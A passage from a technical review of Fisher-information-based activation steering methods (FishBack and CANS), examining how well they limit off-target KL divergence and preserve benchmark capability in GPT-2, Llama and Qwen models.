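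The logit gap between "runs" and "run" has to equal the gap between "makes" and "make", and so on for hundreds of verbs. A real model is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in practice. When it fails, the total KL includes a third part for changes in how evenly the concept affects different verbs. The direction that minimises the total may then no longer minimise the off-target part.

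In the first version of the FishBack paper, Euclidean steering of GPT-2 Small produced 1.82 times as much off-target KL as FishBack for third-person verbs, but only 1.16 times as much for the past tense, both at a concept probability of 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller for the past tense because irregular pairs such as "go" and "went" are less uniform than pairs such as "run" and "runs". With only three concepts, other explanations are possible.

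### Computing the direction at 8 billion parameters

GPT-2 Small is small enough to compute the Jacobian in full. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the residual stream has 4,096 entries, and building the Jacobian would take 4,096 separate derivative calculations at each step. The solution needs only products of G with particular vectors, and Wang and colleagues compute each product Gv in three stages:

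1. Add a tiny multiple of v to the activation, run the later layers, then do the same with the multiple subtracted. The difference between the two results gives the change in the final residual-stream vector.
2. Multiply that change by the Fisher matrix for the final residual-stream vector, using the same shortcut as MISVO but only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Carry the result back to the intervention layer with one backward pass.

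Each product therefore takes two partial forward passes and one partial backward pass. To find the top principal directions of G, the program multiplies G by 70 random vectors. The results span the directions in which G is largest. A second round of 70 products reduces G to a 70-by-70 matrix within that span, and the program keeps the 50 largest eigenvalues and their directions.

Fifty of 4,096 directions are enough only if G has most of its weight in a few directions. Wang and colleagues check this with an effective rank based on the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues, which is low when a few eigenvalues dominate. For GPT-2 Small, the first version of the paper gives effective ranks of 2.4%, 3.7%, 15.2% and 17.1% of the 768 dimensions at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11, or about 18, 28, 117 and 131 directions. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the effective rank was computed from the 50 retained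 eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 50. It was far below 50 at every layer tested and fell to single digits at the deepest. The single-digit values are far enough below the limit to be informative, but they don't rule out a long tail of small eigenvalues.

Inverting G directly would be unstable, because dividing by tiny eigenvalues produces huge steps in directions that hardly affect the output. FishBack therefore adds a damping term α to the diagonal of G, as dual steering does, and solves (G + αI)v = q. In directions where the eigenvalue is much smaller than α, the step is then roughly proportional to q.

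FishBack sets α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, so doubling G also doubles α and leaves the steering direction unchanged. This matters because the overall size of G differs by orders of magnitude between layers. On the larger models, however, only 50 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are retained, so their median is roughly the 25th largest overall. Outside a few dozen directions, the damping should therefore dominate and leave v close to q.

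Steering a context takes 30 steps. For the larger models, Wang and colleagues calculated the Jacobian's effect once, at the original activation, and updated only the token probabilities and q at each step. They found that recalculating the Jacobian's effect each time took about 30 times as much computation and gave worse results, which they attribute to noise in the repeated estimates. They did recalculate it at each step for GPT-2 Small.

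The experiments took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 Llama cases and 30.8 for 900 Qwen cases, or about one and a half to two GPU-minutes per case. Applying a precomputed CAA vector takes one addition per token.

### The direction applied in practice

FishBack adjusts the solved direction before applying it. When G has very uneven eigenvalues, that direction may contain so little of q that reaching the target would require impractically large steps. FishBack therefore splits the direction into a part along q and a part perpendicular to q, then recombines them in new proportions so that the result has a fixed cosine with q. Wang and colleagues set this cosine to 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) on the larger models.

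The fixed angle guarantees some progress on the concept, but it can also rotate the direction past the optimum. The two-entry example shows both effects, with α set to the median eigenvalue of 5:

| Direction | v for a concept change of 0.2 | Length of v | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along q | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| Solved, no damping | (0.020, 0.180) | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| Solved, with damping | (0.060, 0.140) | 0.152 | 0.026 |
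| Fixed cosine of 0.5 with q | (−0.073, 0.273) | 0.283 | 0.061 |

The undamped solution already has a cosine of 0.78 with q. Forcing the cosine down to 0.5 pushes the sensitive entry backwards, so the other entry needs a larger push to compensate. The estimate is then higher than for plain steering along q.

The same thing may happen in the larger models. In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues report that the median cosine between the solved direction and q before this adjustment was between 0.13 and 0.45 on GPT-2 Small, between 0.71 and 0.82 on Llama, and between 0.68 and 0.87 on Qwen. The concern about too little progress therefore applies to the early layers of GPT-2. On the 8-billion-parameter models, the typical solved direction already had a higher cosine with q than the fixed value, so the adjustment lowered it. FishBack's measured gains on those models therefore come from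 a direction that the derivation does not identify as the best one.

### Three verb concepts at matched probability

The tests use three of the verb concepts from the dual steering experiments: the third person ("runs"), the "-ing" form ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). They also use the same context filter, which requires the verb pairs to have at least 70% of the probability before steering. Between 3 and 9 of every 1,000 passages passed. Wang and colleagues used 50 contexts per concept at each layer of GPT-2 Small and Llama, and 100 on Qwen.

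The experiments compare FishBack with CAA and four other existing methods. ActAdd takes the activation difference from a single pair of texts. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. ReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations, and Representation Surgery chooses its change using the covariance of the activations.

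A sixth comparison, the Euclidean ablation, removes G from FishBack and steers along q alone. It is the most informative comparison for judging Fisher information because, like FishBack, it computes a new direction for each context. CAA and ActAdd use one fixed vector everywhere, so some of FishBack's advantage over them could come from adapting to the context.

Wang and colleagues steered each context with each method until the target form held 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the probability of the verb pairs. They calibrated the step size separately for each method and located the exact point where the method crossed each target. At each target, they divided the other method's off-target KL by FishBack's, so a ratio above 1 favours FishBack. They averaged the logarithms of the four ratios for each context, counting only contexts where both methods reached all four targets.

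### Off-target KL on the three models

On GPT-2 Small, the median ratio was between 1.4 and 6.5, depending on the comparison method. On Llama and Qwen, it was between 1.8 and 3.6 at the early and middle layers. Against the Euclidean ablation, the median ratio was 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. At the median, using G therefore reduced off-target KL by about 23%, 44% and 59%, respectively.

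An earlier round of the GPT-2 experiment also compared FishBack with an oracle that picks, for each context, whichever of CAA, ActAdd and ITI caused the lowest off-target KL. No developer could make this choice in advance. The oracle's off-target KL was still 1.44 to 1.65 times FishBack's at the median, and FishBack did better in 72% to 79% of cases. But every method in that round used a step size calibrated for Euclidean steering, and FishBack reached the 90% target in only 48% of the cases that passed calibration. The later experiments fixed this by calibrating each method separately.

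Results vary widely between layers, which the medians don't show. Each comparison in the table below is between FishBack and one of the six other methods on one concept. It counts as significant if FishBack's advantage held after correcting for the number of tests. The two target columns show how often each method reached a required concept probability.

| Model and layer | Significant comparisons | Targets reached, FishBack | Targets reached, Euclidean | Cosine of solved direction with q |
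|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 10 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 14 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 16 of 18 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 18 of 18 | 91.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 15 of 17 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 10 of 18 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 1 of 18 | 99.7% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 15 of 18 | 75.2% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
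| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 18 of 18 | 67.9% | 22.7% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 2 of 18 | 68.5% | 23.3% | 0.87 |

The Qwen ratio of 2.45 is the largest of the three ablation results, but it comes from the most selective sample. Euclidean steering missed most targets on Qwen, so only a minority of contexts could be compared. In the analysis of gains by depth, for example, 106, 67 and 68 of the 300 cases at each of the three layers were usable.

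Wang and colleagues say that the ablation advanced too slowly on Qwen to reach the higher targets. This is surprising, because a sufficiently small step along q, by definition, raises the concept more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The ablation's failure over 30 steps suggests that the model's response was strongly nonlinear along the path. Llama allows a cleaner comparison, because both methods reached nearly every target.

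The fixed-vector methods also missed many targets, particularly at early layers. ActAdd reached only 12.7% of them at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. Comparisons with a fixed-vector method include only the contexts where it reached the target, which probably makes it look better than it would across all contexts.

### Does the Jacobian matter?

Wang and colleagues also tried a version without the Jacobian. It takes the Fisher matrix that dual steering uses, which is defined for the final residual-stream vector, and applies it unchanged at the earlier layer. This is possible because the residual-stream vectors at the two layers have the same number of entries, but it does not account for what the later layers do.

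The version without the Jacobian caused more off-target KL than FishBack on GPT-2 Small and Qwen. The median ratios ranged from 1.35 to 2.72 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.41 to 3.56 on Qwen, all significant. On Llama, this version reached all four targets in so few contexts that the comparison was inconclusive. The ratio generally grew towards the output, although leaving out the Jacobian should matter less there because fewer layers remain. The paper offers no mechanism for this.

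Wang and colleagues say the version without the Jacobian did poorly on the 8-billion-parameter models because its solved direction was almost parallel to q, with a cosine of 0.90 to 0.95. They conclude that this version reduces to Euclidean steering. But the procedure then sets every direction, including this one, to the same fixed cosine with q. It does this by enlarging the small component perpendicular to q, so a direction that starts about 20 degrees from q ends up 60 degrees from it. The applied direction is therefore not close to Euclidean steering. The experiment supports including the Jacobian when the rest of the procedure is held constant, but it does not show how the version without it would perform if the direction were applied as solved.

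### The loss of the advantage at 75% depth

FishBack's advantage almost disappeared at layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 36 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to two changes in G at that depth. Its eigenvalues are less uneven, so correcting for them can help less, and its effective rank falls to single digits, so the correction can act in only a few directions.

A correlation across contexts supports this. At early layers, qᵀGq, a measure of how far q lies along sensitive directions, did not predict the size of the gain. At the deepest layers, its rank correlation with the gain was 0.42 on Llama and 0.56 on Qwen. The remaining gains therefore tended to be larger in contexts where steering along q would cause more collateral damage, which is where the correction should help in theory.

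The fixed cosine is another possible explanation. In a simplified case where the output is equally sensitive to some directions and insensitive to all others, the solved direction is the insensitive part of q. If the program then forces its cosine with q to 0.5, the quadratic estimate is lower than for Euclidean steering only if the original cosine was below about 0.76. On Llama and Qwen, the median cosine was between 0.68 and 0.76 at the early and middle layers, where FishBack had an advantage, and 0.82 and 0.87 at the deepest, where it did not. For GPT-2 Small, with a fixed cosine of 0.3, the threshold is about 0.53. All of its layers were below that, and FishBack kept its advantage at every layer, including layer 11 of 12.

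This calculation is too simple to settle the matter, since it predicts no gain at Qwen's layer 18, where all 18 comparisons favoured FishBack. An easy test would be to repeat the experiment at the deepest layers with the solved direction left unchanged, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. If the advantage returned, the fixed cosine would have caused the loss, and Fisher information could still be useful at that depth.

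### The validity radius

A quadratic estimate is reliable only for small changes. Wang and colleagues prove that there is a critical radius within which the estimate of the KL value is accurate. Taylor's theorem shows where such a radius comes from. Let u be a direction of length one and r the distance moved along it. The estimate is ½r²uᵀGu. If the third derivative of the KL divergence along u is never larger than M over that distance, the omitted terms add up to at most Mr³/6. The error is then at most a fraction ε of the estimate as long as

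r ≤ 3ε · uᵀGu / M

The radius is smallest in directions where the quadratic term is small compared with the higher-order terms. Beyond the radius, the estimate can be too high or too low, as Entesari and colleagues also point out.

Steering often needs changes too large for a local expansion to be accurate. In tests reported in the blog post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a linear expansion of the loss failed on 92% of inputs in the median setting at a steering strength of 1.

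### An accurate value and a useful direction

The direction v can remain useful after the KL estimate has become inaccurate. As long as the true KL increases whenever the estimate does, the same v minimises both. An error changes the chosen direction only if it affects some directions more than others.

Wang and colleagues also derive how much a wrong direction costs. If v* is the optimal change and v is another change with the same effect on the concept, the extra cost in the quadratic estimate is

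½(v − v*)ᵀG(v − v*)

Deviations from v* along insensitive directions therefore add almost nothing to the estimated damage, but even small deviations along sensitive directions can add a lot. If v* lies along the least sensitive direction and G has a κ of 10 million, a deviation of 1% of the length of v* along the most sensitive direction would make the estimate about 1,000 times as large. For the same reason, the angle between two vectors is a poor measure of how much their damage differs.

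Wang and colleagues tested the direction on small synthetic models, where they could find the exact KL-minimising change by search. Each model was a random affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) followed by a softmax. The activations had 4, 8 or 16 entries, with 300 cases of each size. The changes exceeded the critical radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183, depending on model size, but the median cosine between the Fisher direction and the exact minimiser was still above 0.997. Euclidean steering caused 1.82 times as much KL in the median case.

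The result is weaker evidence for separating value from direction than the factors suggest, because the approximation can stay accurate well beyond the critical radius, which only marks how far accuracy is guaranteed. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, setting M to about 0.096, the largest third derivative a two-token softmax can have, gives a guaranteed radius of 0.003 for a 10% error. The actual error does not reach 10% until the logit gap has shifted by about 0.3, roughly 100 times as far. The synthetic test does not report the error of the KL value, so the value may still have been fairly accurate at the distances tested. If so, the test did not include a case where the direction was good but the value was bad.

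The synthetic models also had no nonlinear layers before the softmax. In a real model, an intervention at layer 8 of 32 passes through 24 further layers. Their nonlinearity could change some directions much more than others, and so lead the method to choose a poor direction. The experiments on Llama and Qwen include these layers, so they are better evidence that the chosen direction remains useful. They compare it only with the directions from other methods, because no one can search a 4,096-dimensional space for the exact minimiser.

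FishBack's results support using Fisher information to choose between directions at early and middle layers. However, Wang and colleagues do not compare predicted KL with measured KL on GPT-2, Llama or Qwen in the main text or appendices, so the results don't show whether ½vᵀGv reliably predicts how much divergence a given intervention will cause.

### Which changes count as off-target

The off-target KL in these experiments covers less of the distribution than the version in the separability theorem. The theorem's version includes the merged verb pairs, while the experiments drop them and rescale the remaining probabilities. The dropped tokens initially hold most of the probability because of the filter on contexts.

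Suppose the verb pairs start with 70% of the probability, "the" with 20% and "a" with 10%, and steering changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%. The model is now much less likely to produce a verb, but "the" is still twice as likely as "a", so the off-target KL used in the experiments is zero. The theorem's version is 0.18 nats. The experimental measure would also miss a shift from "run" to "makes", where the verb changes along with its ending.

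The first version of the paper merged the verb pairs and kept them in when measuring off-target KL. On GPT-2 Small, Euclidean steering caused 2.51 times as much off-target KL as FishBack at a concept probability of 30%, and 1.32 times as much at 90%. So FishBack's advantage on that model does not depend on excluding the verbs.

Both measures cover a single next-token prediction, in a context where the model was already about to produce a verb. Steering "run" towards "runs" with little effect on the other candidates is useful, but a developer worried about collateral damage would also want to know whether the model can still do arithmetic, follow instructions or write coherent text several sentences later. Because FishBack's G covers only the next token, the method could do well on its own measure partly by moving the change into directions that barely change the current prediction but affect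 later ones. Such a change could still be harmful, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later tokens.

FishBack also computes a separate path for each context and needs a list of word pairs to define the concept. A developer who wants to make a model more honest has no such list and would normally add the same vector for every prompt. To choose that vector using Fisher information, the developer would have to average G over many contexts, including ones unrelated to the concept. Wang and colleagues do not test a vector chosen this way.

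## CANS: a Fisher budget checked against MMLU, BBH and IFEval

FishBack computes a new direction for every context and measures the damage on a single next-token prediction. *CANS* (Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering; Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averages Fisher information over general text and uses it to set one fixed intervention for all prompts. It then tests the steered model on MMLU, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

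### A scaling factor for every neuron

CANS rescales each feed-forward neuron j by its own factor αⱼ. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, and CANS calculates all their factors from two numbers per neuron, a benefit gⱼ and a penalty Fⱼ.

The benefit is computed from the model's own responses. To make a model refuse harmful requests, Wu and colleagues collected 256 refusals from the unmodified model and marked the first phrase in each that signals refusal, such as "not ethical". The benefit gⱼ is the rate at which the average log-probability of the marked phrases rises as αⱼ rises. A positive gⱼ favours amplifying the neuron, and a negative one favours weakening it. To reduce toxicity, they marked toxic phrases and reversed the sign of gⱼ. To reduce hallucination, they marked the answers in truthful responses.

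The estimate of collateral damage uses unrelated text. The unmodified model takes the first 128 tokens of a passage from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a prompt and generates four continuations of up to 64 tokens each. One backward pass per continuation gives the derivative of its log-probability with respect to every αⱼ. Squaring these derivatives and averaging over continuations gives Fⱼ, the Fisher information for that neuron's factor. If only neuron j changes, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is ½Fⱼ(αⱼ − 1)².

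The KL divergence in CANS covers a whole continuation and puts the original distribution first. It therefore equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over text that the unmodified model generates. This means the same continuations remain valid at any intervention strength, which was not true for MISVO.

With Δⱼ = αⱼ − 1, the method solves

maximise Σⱼ gⱼΔⱼ, subject to ½ Σⱼ (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ² ≤ ε

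where ε is the budget and λ is a damping term, set to the median Fⱼ. The solution is

Δⱼ = c · gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ), with c = √(2ε / Σₖ gₖ²/(Fₖ + λ))

FishBack minimises predicted collateral damage for a fixed benefit, while CANS maximises the benefit for a fixed amount of predicted damage. Both solutions take the form of a gradient divided by Fisher information. But CANS uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for Llama-3-8B would have more than 200 billion entries.

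CANS then limits every factor to between 0.25 and 1.75 for safety and toxicity, but sets no limit for hallucination. Finally, it multiplies the factors into the neurons' output weights, so the steered model runs as fast as the original.

### Two neurons sharing a budget

Suppose neuron A has a benefit of 0.6 and a Fisher value of 4, and neuron B has a benefit of −0.3 and a Fisher value of 0.5, with damping already included in the Fisher values. The budget is 0.06 nats. Dividing benefit by Fisher value gives 0.15 for A and −0.6 for B, and c is √(0.12/0.27), or about 0.67. CANS raises A's factor by 0.10 and lowers B's by 0.40. B changes four times as much because A's benefit is only twice as large in magnitude, while its Fisher value is eight times as large.

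The table compares this with three simpler rules that spend the same budget.

| Rule | Factor for A | Factor for B | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit divided by cost (CANS) | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Equal change to both | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.147 |
| In proportion to benefit | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.128 |
| Strongest gradient only | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.104 |

A gain of 0.18 makes the target phrases about 20% more likely. Changing only the neuron with the strongest gradient gives a 42% smaller gain, because changing that neuron also uses up the Fisher budget quickly.

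### From the budget to measured KL

To test the Fisher estimate of KL divergence, Wu and colleagues scaled groups of 8,000 neurons by 0.5 and measured the divergence on the reference continuations. They left λ out of the estimate, since it is not part of the KL expansion. Almost all predictions were within 20% of the measured value on both models. This is a stricter test than Shafran and Geva's comparison over a very wide range of strengths.

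The result also implies that interactions between neurons nearly cancelled in the tested groups, unless higher-order errors offset them. A diagonal estimate leaves these interactions out, adding up the damage from each neuron as if the others stayed fixed. But 8,000 neurons form about 32 million pairs, so even small interactions can have a large combined effect. If all the neurons did equal damage, an average correlation of just 0.000025 between their effects would change the total by 20%.

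They may not cancel in the interventions that CANS applies. The test gave every neuron in a group the same factor, while CANS chooses the size and sign of each change so that all of them push the target phrases the same way. If these changes also push other tokens the same way, the damage accumulates. In the two-neuron example, the full quadratic estimate of the damage is 0.06 − 0.04F_AB, where F_AB is the off-diagonal Fisher entry for the pair and can lie anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. The estimate is 0.10 nats if F_AB is −1, which is two-thirds over budget, and 0.02 nats if F_AB is 1.

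Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report no experiment that adds the interactions back. Checking a finished set of factors would take little compute because it doesn't require the full matrix. For each continuation, a program could multiply every neuron's derivative by its Δⱼ, add the results and square the sum. Half the average of these squares is the full quadratic estimate, including every pair.

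Damping is one of two further reasons why the budget ε does not predict the KL divergence. For a neuron with the median Fⱼ, half of what CANS counts against the budget comes from λ and only half is estimated KL. For neurons below the median, the share from λ is larger.

The other reason is the limit on the factors. At the largest budgets, the formula gave Δⱼ values as large as 20.57 for safety on Qwen3-4B and 42.25 for toxicity, which the limit cuts to 0.75. For the neuron at 20.57, this reduces the estimated damage by a factor of about 750, and CANS does not reallocate the unused budget to other neurons. The limit affected at most 0.352% of neurons in any setting, but those neurons may have accounted for a large share of the budget.

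Because the Fisher estimate of KL divergence is diagonal, the limited factors still give the highest predicted benefit for the estimated divergence they produce. But with the limit, doubling ε no longer doubles even that estimate. Wu and colleagues plot the measured KL divergence after applying the limit and say that the budget generally controls it, though they do not tabulate the gap between the budget and the measured value. A developer should therefore treat ε as a strength setting and measure the KL divergence separately.

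### From measured KL to benchmark scores

To test the link to capability, Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by Fⱼ and took groups of 8,000 from different percentile ranges. They doubled the activations of one group at a time and measured the KL divergence and the scores on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. Groups that increased the KL divergence more tended to produce lower scores. The paper plots each benchmark separately, but its discussion describes the relation only as a correlation and gives no coefficients. It does report straight-line fits between the marked phrases and the target behaviour, which explain 92.7% of the variation for safety and 97.8% for toxicity.

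The experiment supports a general trend, but it doesn't give a developer a way to convert nats into lost benchmark points. It also makes a correlation fairly easy to find, because the percentile ranges run from neurons that barely affect the output to neurons that affect it strongly. The test therefore compares mild damage with severe damage, while a developer usually has to choose between several mild interventions.

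*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL divergence on WikiText with benchmark scores for quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision. It covered 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL and the average score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original model, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral. Limiting the comparison to these versions also weakened Devstral's correlation from −0.89 to −0.22 on MMLU and from −0.73 to −0.10 on IFEval.

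Part of this drop comes from how the "closest" group was defined. Nikolić and colleagues set its boundary at a KL value below which the correlation was not significant, and any correlation tends to weaken over a narrower range. Within the same groups, KL still correlated with the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but it did not indicate whether those changes were improvements.

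CANS may operate in a similar range. The boundaries were 0.064 nats per token for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Wu and colleagues' safety budget for Qwen3-4B is 1.67 nats for a continuation of up to 64 tokens, or about 0.026 nats per token at full length. The comparison is rough, because the models and the type of change differ and the budget is not the measured KL. If the comparison holds, a KL limit would help keep a model out of the range where damage is severe, but would rank interventions within the limit poorly.

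### Why KL and accuracy come apart

As in the two-token example, KL divergence can rise without changing which answer the model chooses. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that the most likely token can change only if the intervention moves probability equal to at least half the gap between the top two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, at least a quarter of the total probability has to move.

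Felicio also measured how often the top token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. For small perturbations, the gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to the perturbation's size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Halving KL would therefore prevent only about 29% of the top-token changes.

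The share of top tokens that changed at a given KL divergence also depended on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats per token, it ranged from 1.3% to 5.7%. Most of this variation arises because KL is an average that a few tokens can dominate. In solutions to school math problems from GSM8K, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so fewer top tokens change at the same KL than in ordinary prose.

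Benchmarks can hide large shifts for a related reason. In one example from *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026), quantizing a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, by only 0.2 points, but it changed 4.84% of the model's predictions and moved 56% of the next-token probability after the prompt to different tokens. Much of that probability may have moved between different ways to begin an answer, which need not change the answer the model prefers.

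Gains and losses can also cancel out in the accuracy score. Suppose an intervention changes whether the model is right on 40 of 570 MMLU questions. If 30 of the changes are losses and 10 are gains, accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points. If there are 20 of each, accuracy stays the same.

The most extreme case comes from pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats per token on GSM8K, with nearly the same share of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Although pruning differs from steering, this example rules out any general conversion from KL to accuracy. Wu and colleagues' Llama experiment could not have revealed such a case because all its interventions were of the same kind.

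### Capability after steering

The table gives each method's results at the setting with the least unwanted behaviour. For safety, the rate is the share of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench that succeed. For toxicity, it is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. For hallucination, it is the share of 400 TruthfulQA questions answered untruthfully. Capability is the average of the MMLU, BBH and IFEval scores.

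| Target and model | Rate, original | Rate, gradient-only | Rate, CANS | Capability change, gradient-only | Capability change, CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B | 14.00% | 1.25% | 1.00% | −8.56 | −3.56 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.50% | 1.50% | 1.75% | −2.93 | −1.11 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.33% | 17.00% | 16.50% | −0.33 | +1.41 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17% | 4.33% | 1.00% | −1.71 | +0.48 |
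| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.75% | 3.25% | 0.75% | −4.30 | −0.06 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.50% | 30.00% | 29.75% | −0.40 | +0.11 |

The budget controls the intervention's strength. For safety on Qwen3-4B, raising it from about 0.021 to 1.67 cut the attack success rate from 10.00% to 1.75% and lowered capability by 0.68 points. The larger budget is 80 times the smaller one, but factors below the limit move only about nine times as far from 1, because their change grows with the square root of the budget.

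Many of the capability changes are too small to interpret. Each benchmark had between 540 and 570 questions or prompts. If 10% of the results switched between right and wrong, the average of the three scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 0.68-point loss could therefore be due to chance, as could the 1.41-point gain on Llama-2. The losses on Llama-3 are well outside this range.

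The gradient-only baseline selects the neurons with the highest gradients, 8,000 for safety and toxicity and 1,000 for hallucination, and changes them all by the same proportion. Comparing only the strongest settings can exaggerate the difference between this baseline and CANS. On Qwen3-4B safety, a slightly weaker gradient-only setting practically tied with CANS, with an attack success rate of 2.25% and a capability of 73.48, against 1.75% and 73.37 for CANS. On Llama-3, CANS kept its advantage. With both methods at a capability of about 65.5, attacks succeeded 5.25% of the time with the gradient-only method and 1.00% with CANS.

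Even on Llama-3, Fisher information may not fully explain the reduced damage. CANS changes every neuron rather than a selected few, gives each one its own factor, and can amplify some while weakening others. Any of these differences could reduce the damage. A fairer control would keep the rest of CANS but make each Δⱼ proportional to gⱼ, as in the third row of the two-neuron table. Setting λ far above every Fⱼ would do this without any new code. Wu and colleagues do not report such a run, so their experiments show that CANS as a whole preserves capability well, but not how much Fⱼ contributes.

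The three benchmarks also miss some likely kinds of collateral damage. The safety version makes refusal phrases more probable, but the paper does not test whether the model starts refusing harmless requests. For hallucination, one of the marked "true" answers is "I don't know", and TruthfulQA generally counts such answers as truthful. A model could therefore bring its hallucination rate close to zero by declining to answer more often. This would make it less useful, and MMLU might not detect the change.

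Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination, toxicity and unsafe answers in turn. The model lost less capability over the three stages with CANS than with fine-tuning on example responses. CANS recalculated the benefits before each stage but reused the costs from the original model. This doesn't account for how costs combine. If two stages each raise the same neuron's factor by 0.2, the estimated total cost is four times that of one stage, not twice.

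### The choice of reference text

Fⱼ measures only how much neuron j matters on the reference text. A neuron that matters for writing code but stays inactive in Wikipedia prose has an Fⱼ close to zero, so CANS treats changing it as nearly harmless. Damping limits the problem. With λ at the median Fⱼ, a neuron whose Fⱼ is zero can change at most twice as much as a neuron with the median Fⱼ and the same gradient. But damping gives the same protection to every neuron that the text does not exercise, whether that neuron is essential to some other skill or does nothing.

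To test how much the choice of text matters, Wu and colleagues recalculated Fⱼ using 1,024 prompts from Tulu 3, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. WikiText and Tulu 3 gave similar results overall, although the instruction data might have been expected to protect IFEval scores better. WikiText sometimes did better. For example, when Qwen3-4B was steered away from toxicity, using WikiText preserved more capability at a similar toxicity rate.

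One explanation is that the same neurons have high Fⱼ on most English text, in which case almost any broad sample would do. However, the comparison averages the three benchmarks, which could hide a gain on IFEval and a loss elsewhere. It also uses the same budgets for both sources, although the same budget can produce different KL divergences when Fⱼ differs.

Other results also suggest that better-matched text would not fully solve the problem. Nikolić and colleagues repeated their analysis with KL measured on responses to instructions, and the correlation with benchmark scores among near-original models was still close to zero for Qwen and weak for Devstral. In Felicio's data, the number of changed tokens at a given KL varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between texts for the same model. A KL limit set on Wikipedia prose therefore allows a different number of changed tokens in a mathematics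 solution, even at the same KL.

Neither the Tulu comparison nor the benchmarks cover a skill very different from what is in both sources. A more demanding test would be to steer a model using Fisher estimates from WikiText, measure its ability to write code or answer in another language, and then repeat this with estimates from text that uses that skill. If the model lost much less of the skill the second time, at the same level of target behaviour, developers would need reference text for every skill they wanted to protect.

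## How large an intervention can be before local expansions fail

Even with well-chosen reference text, a Fisher estimate becomes unreliable above some steering strength. That strength differs between experiments on loss, activations and KL limits, partly because they test different expansions.

### A radius for linear changes in loss

The blog post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* asks how far a model's loss changes in proportion to steering strength. The loss on one input is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. When a developer adds a steering vector at strength α, the Taylor expansion up to third order is

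loss(α) ≈ loss(0) + aα + ½bα² + ⅙cα³

where a is the slope along the vector, b the curvature and c the third derivative, all at α = 0. Much informal reasoning about steering keeps only the term aα, so that doubling the strength doubles the effect. The post accepts this approximation as long as the sizes of the other two terms add up to at most a fraction ε of the linear one. Dividing by α, the limit is where

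½|b|α + ⅙|c|α² = ε|a|

and solving this quadratic equation gives the radius

α* = (√(9b² + 24ε|a||c|) − 3|b|) / (2|c|)

The default tolerance is ε = 0.5. Each of the three derivatives takes about one pass of automatic differentiation. The formula adds absolute values, so it is too conservative when the second-order and third-order terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. It also ignores fourth-order and higher terms, so its result may not hold for the model itself.

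The two-token example shows how this radius differs from one for KL divergence. The tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and α is now the shift in their logit gap. If the next token is the likely one, the loss has a slope of −0.1, a curvature of 0.09 and a third derivative of −0.072, which gives a radius of 0.90. If it is the unlikely one, the slope is 0.9 and the other two derivatives stay the same, so the radius is 4.5. The KL divergence does not depend on which token comes next. At a shift of 0.90, its quadratic estimate is about 21% too low in one direction and 27% too high in the other.

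The post therefore tests whether loss is linear, while the Fisher formula holds only where KL divergence is quadratic. KL divergence has no slope at α = 0, so the post's formula would always give a radius of zero for it. The equivalent test for KL divergence compares the third-order term with the second-order one, as FishBack's validity radius does.

### Predicted and measured radii on eight models

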